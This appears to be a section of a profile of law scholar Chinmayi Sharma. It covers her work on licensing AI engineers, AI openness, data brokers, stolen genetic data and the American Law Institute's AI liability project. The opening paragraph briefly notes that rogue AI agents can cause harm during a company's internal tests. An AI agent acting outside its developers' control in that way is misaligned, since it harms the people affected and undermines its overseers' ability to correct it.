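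She still wanted AI engineering to become a profession, and told Gosier that this would let engineers object to an order without having to resign. But she said that passing a licensing law would not be a quick fix, and that engineers first needed ways to meet, share information and learn from one another. The article had also warned that the process could take years, so her emphasis has changed more than her position. Rogue agents make the article's research exemption more important, because an agent can cause harm during a company's internal tests, before there is any product to sell, and the exemption could leave the engineers running those tests with no licence that could be revoked.

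## What else has she written at Fordham, and which bodies does she advise?

At Fordham, Sharma has also written with various co-authors about open AI models, data brokers and stolen genetic data. These articles have little to do with licences, and each takes a different legal approach.

### Which parts of an AI system are open?

People usually call an AI model open if anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that the weights are only one of eight parts that can be open or closed. Parth Nobel has a doctorate in electrical engineering, and Alan Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota and Lawfare's research director. The three first wrote about the subject in a Lawfare essay, *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024). By August 2025 they had drafted the full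 article, then called *Unbundling AI Openness*.

| Part | What it is | What opening it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The chips and data centres that train and run the model | Giving outside researchers time on them |
| Data | The text, images and other material the model learns from | Publishing the dataset |
| Source code | The programs that define, train and run the model | Letting others read and reuse the code |
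| Model weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Letting anyone download them |
| System prompts | Standing instructions the company gives the model | Publishing the instructions |
| Operational control and records | The power to monitor and change a running system, and the logs of what it does | Sharing the logs with outside auditors |
| Applications | The products people use, such as a chatbot | Letting others inspect or adapt the product |
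| Labour | The people who build the system | Letting outsiders take part in the work |

The authors use "differential openness" to mean that each part of an AI system has its own scale of openness. A part is more open the more outsiders can see how it works, examine or use it, and help make it. Meta, for instance, let people download the weights of its Llama models but kept the training data to itself. A programmer can build a product on Llama, but a novelist can't easily tell from the weights whether Meta trained it on her books.

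Opening a part of an AI system can serve one of the goals the authors consider (safety, innovation, democratic control and national security) and damage another. One of their examples of harm is an open dataset that developers had used to train popular image generators before an investigation found images of child sexual abuse in it. But outsiders could check the dataset only because it was open.

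They complain that policymakers rarely make these distinctions. A 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, dealt almost entirely with releasing weights, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan more or less equates "open source" with "open weight". The authors argue that treating openness as a yes-or-no question makes a ban a serious option. Governments once tried to restrict some kinds of open-source software, such as strong encryption, but never came close to banning all of it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety certifications that the most powerful open-weight models couldn't have obtained, because a developer can't monitor or repair copies that other people have downloaded.

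That is also a good reason for regulators to worry about weights first. A company can stop sharing its chips or logs whenever it likes, but it can't take back weights that thousands of people have already copied.

*Unbundling AI Openness* considers five areas of law that policymakers could use: liability, competition, intellectual property, trade controls and government support. Each suits some parts of an AI system better than others. Export controls can restrict chips, copyright law affects training data, and a government could buy computing time for universities. The draft's abstract offered policymakers a "playbook", while the published version offers a research agenda and says it does not prescribe specific policies, which is more modest and probably more accurate. The article will help a legislator ask better questions about whether a company may release a dangerous model's weights,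 but it won't settle that decision.

### What carries over from open-source software

The article draws on Sharma's earlier research for much of its account of open-source software, including how its licences work and why companies contribute to it. It uses that history mainly to show why AI is different. Ordinary source code is useful on its own, but an AI model's source code is much less useful without the weights, the data and enough chips.

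Volunteers maintained Log4j, the logging code at the centre of her earlier article, whereas Llama comes from Meta. The authors argue that Meta released it partly to make its design an industry standard and to undercut rivals that charge for access. They compare this with Google's Android, which was open enough to attract app developers and customers but didn't make it easier to compete with Google's operating system. Sharma made a similar argument in 2019 about platforms that open their APIs while they need outside developers. An AI model's developer also depends on other companies. Chip companies, cloud providers and publishers can all restrict access to what they supply, and electricity companies increasingly influence which data centres get built.

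The article misstates a survey finding. The authors write that employees of firms such as Google, Microsoft and IBM make nearly half of open-source contributions, but the survey they cite found that 48.7% of respondents were paid by an employer for contributing. That figure is a share of respondents, not of contributions, and their employers could be firms of any kind.

Sharma would exempt people who give code away from both liability and her proposed licence. That seems fair for a volunteer, but it is harder to defend now that those giving code away include a company worth more than a trillion dollars that expects to profit from doing so. Nobel and colleagues cite a forthcoming article by Bryan Choi, who argues that even open-source contributors should sometimes face negligence claims for defective code.

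### One request to every data broker

Data brokers collect personal information and sell it. *Brokering Safety* (Sharma, Kadri and Adler, 2026) is about stalkers and violent partners who use brokers to find people in hiding. According to the journal's summary, an abuser can do this with a search, a few clicks and a few dollars, and moving house or changing one's name doesn't stop the brokers. A victim can ask a broker to remove her details, but there are many brokers to ask.

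The article calls for a system in which one request hides a victim's information at every broker, so that the industry does the work instead of the victim. Brokers say the First Amendment gives them a right to use the data, and the article makes three arguments against that claim. Sharma had already faced a version of this objection when she proposed security standards for software.

*Brokered Violence* (Adler, Kadri and Sharma, 2025), a Lawfare essay, applies the argument to the case of Vance Boelter, whom prosecutors charged with shooting two Minnesota legislators and their spouses in June 2025. Police found a handwritten list of 11 people-search websites in his car, with notes on which gave the most detail for the lowest price.

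California's new deletion tool already does something similar by letting people send requests to brokers in bulk, and Connecticut will soon copy it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Broker Issue Brief* (2026). That makes the proposal look practical, but the Forum also warns that such tools can endanger their users if they aren't secure. Leaking a list of abuse victims who are trying to hide would be especially dangerous.

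The *California Law Review* published two responses. *The One-Stop-Shop Is One Step in the Right Direction* blames federal policymakers for failing to update the law when some states and other countries have done so. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* focuses more on systems that can reconstruct and predict facts about a person over time. A broker might delete an address and later infer it again from other records, so a single request would have to keep applying after the first deletion.

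### Genetic data and the cloakroom

In *Bailing Out Biometrics*, Sharma and Gordon (2025) apply a much older idea, bailment, to stolen genetic data. Bailment is the legal relationship created when, for example, someone leaves a coat at a cloakroom. The cloakroom doesn't own the coat but must take reasonable care of it. They argue that courts should treat companies that hold biometric data, such as a person's DNA, in much the same way.

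Their main example is 23andMe, which sold genetic tests to the public. In 2023 hackers took biometric and family-history data on nearly seven million people, and by 2025 the company's data was up for auction in a bankruptcy court. Companies' contracts often disclaim responsibility for such losses. Sharma and Gordon argue that, without a new statute, judges can refuse to enforce terms that are grossly unfair or conflict with public policy, and can look past the label a contract gives to a relationship.

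The comparison isn't perfect, because the owner of a coat gets it back, while a 23andMe customer never gave up her DNA and the company holds only a record of it. A court would have to put a value on the loss and decide what returning the data means. Deletion seems the most sensible answer to the second question.

Prince writes in *Genes For Sale!* that TTAM, a new non-profit belonging to the company's cofounder, won the auction, and concedes that many people's alarm about the sale could look excessive in hindsight. But that outcome depended on who happened to bid the most, which is a poor safeguard.

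Sharma's next article with Adler, *Immigration Enforcement Intermediaries*, is due in the *BYU Law Review* in 2027, and a draft dates from March 2026. Its title suggests that it covers the businesses and other organisations that help immigration authorities find people, so data brokers may well come up again.

### Talking about AI liability

The draft on immigration is on the reading list for *AI harm, accountability, and cybersecurity with Dr Chinmayi Sharma* (2026), a podcast interview that the London School of Economics recorded in June. In it, she discussed how and why AI causes harm, who should be held responsible, and how it relates to cybersecurity. She has also discussed the case for and against regulating open models in Lawfare's *Chinny Sharma and Yonathan Arbel on the Promises and Perils of Open-Source AI*.

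Her most specialised public event on liability was a panel at a conference that Lawfare ran with Georgetown's Institute for Law and Technology. *Old Laws, New Tech* (Sharma, Sharkey and colleagues, 2024) covered how traditional legal doctrines apply to AI. Sharma moderated, and the speakers were Catherine Sharkey, Bryan Choi and Katrina Geddes, who works on intellectual property. Lawfare released the recording on 26 December 2024. Sharkey and Choi now also advise the American Law Institute's project on AI.

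### The American Law Institute project

The American Law Institute's Council approved the project in October 2024, according to the institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The institute is best known for its Restatements, which set out the rules that courts already apply. Mark Geistfeld of New York University, one of the two law professors in charge of the project, said there were too few AI cases to restate, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. A set of Principles can go beyond existing cases. Geistfeld says the aim is to work out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require", according to Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026).

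For now the project covers bodily injury and property damage, which would include harm to a patient whose pneumonia a hospital's AI tool missed. The institute is leaving copyright, defamation and privacy to other projects, so most of the harms in Sharma's articles on brokers and biometrics fall outside this one.

One open question is whether an AI system is a product or a service. Strict liability can apply to sellers of defective products, but usually not to service providers. Another open question is how to divide responsibility among the company that trains a model, the company that builds a product on it, and the user. Geistfeld also expects trouble over proving causation, since an AI system may give a harmful answer only some of the time. He compares this to lawsuits over drugs and toxic chemicals, where a victim often can't show for certain what made her ill. He also lists the widespread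 use of open-source code in AI models as a difficulty, a subject Sharma knows better than most tort scholars.

Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale lead the project as its reporters and write the drafts. Sharma is one of about fifty advisers, who read the drafts and discuss them with the reporters. The group includes judges, lawyers who represent injured people, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The American Law Institute shows preliminary drafts only to participants and the Council, so the public can't tell what Sharma has suggested or whether the reporters agreed.

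The project is still some way from an official position. At the annual meeting in May 2026, members voted on drafts from seven other projects but none on AI, according to the American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026). The institute scheduled an online meeting for advisers and interested members on 26 June, and another in Philadelphia on 30 October to discuss a preliminary draft. A draft becomes the institute's position only when members approve it at an annual meeting, and the next one is in May 2027.

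The whole project could take years. The institute began its recent Restatement on remedies in 2019, and members approved the last sections in 2026. But members can approve a project in stages, and courts can adopt parts of it before the official volume is out. Hawaii's supreme court has already done so with the remedies Restatement's approach to punitive damages.

### Other posts and an industry tie

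Sharma also holds several part-time positions. Most are fellowships of a kind usually given to people who work full-time elsewhere and write papers or speak at events for the organisation. Biographies differ on some titles. In 2026 LSE called her a research affiliate of the Institute for Law & AI and Georgetown's privacy centre called her a non-resident fellow there, but the institute itself lists her as a visiting senior fellow. Georgetown also lists her on Lawfare's masthead, which is consistent with the title of contributing editor she gives in her openness article. The Atlantic Council describes her role at the Center for Democracy & Technology as part of an outside engagement programme, while Georgetown calls it another fellowship.

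| Body | What it does | Her role | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfare | Publishes articles and podcasts on law, technology and national security | Contributing editor | Nobel and colleagues, March 2026 |
| Institute for Law & AI | Researches legal questions about AI | Visiting senior fellow | Institute for Law & AI, June 2026 |
| Georgetown Center on Privacy & Technology | Studies privacy and surveillance | Distinguished fellow | Institute for Law & AI, June 2026 |
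| Center for AI & Digital Policy | Campaigns for AI rules that protect rights | Member of its academic network | Institute for Law & AI, June 2026 |
| Atlantic Council, Cyber Statecraft Initiative | Works on cybersecurity policy | Nonresident fellow | Atlantic Council, September 2026 |
| Strauss Center, University of Texas | Studies international security and law | Cybersecurity and technology fellow | Atlantic Council, September 2026 |
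| Center for Democracy & Technology | Campaigns for civil rights online | Participant in its outside technology programme | Atlantic Council, September 2026 |

She is also a member of the Microsoft Responsible AI Committee. Her biographies don't explain what the committee does, who else belongs to it or whether members are paid, so it is unclear whether she gives the company outside advice or has any say over its products. Microsoft sells AI products and owns GitHub, which hosts much of the open-source code she writes about, so it has a stake in many of the rules she discusses. Sharma discloses the membership on the first page of *Untangling AI Openness*.
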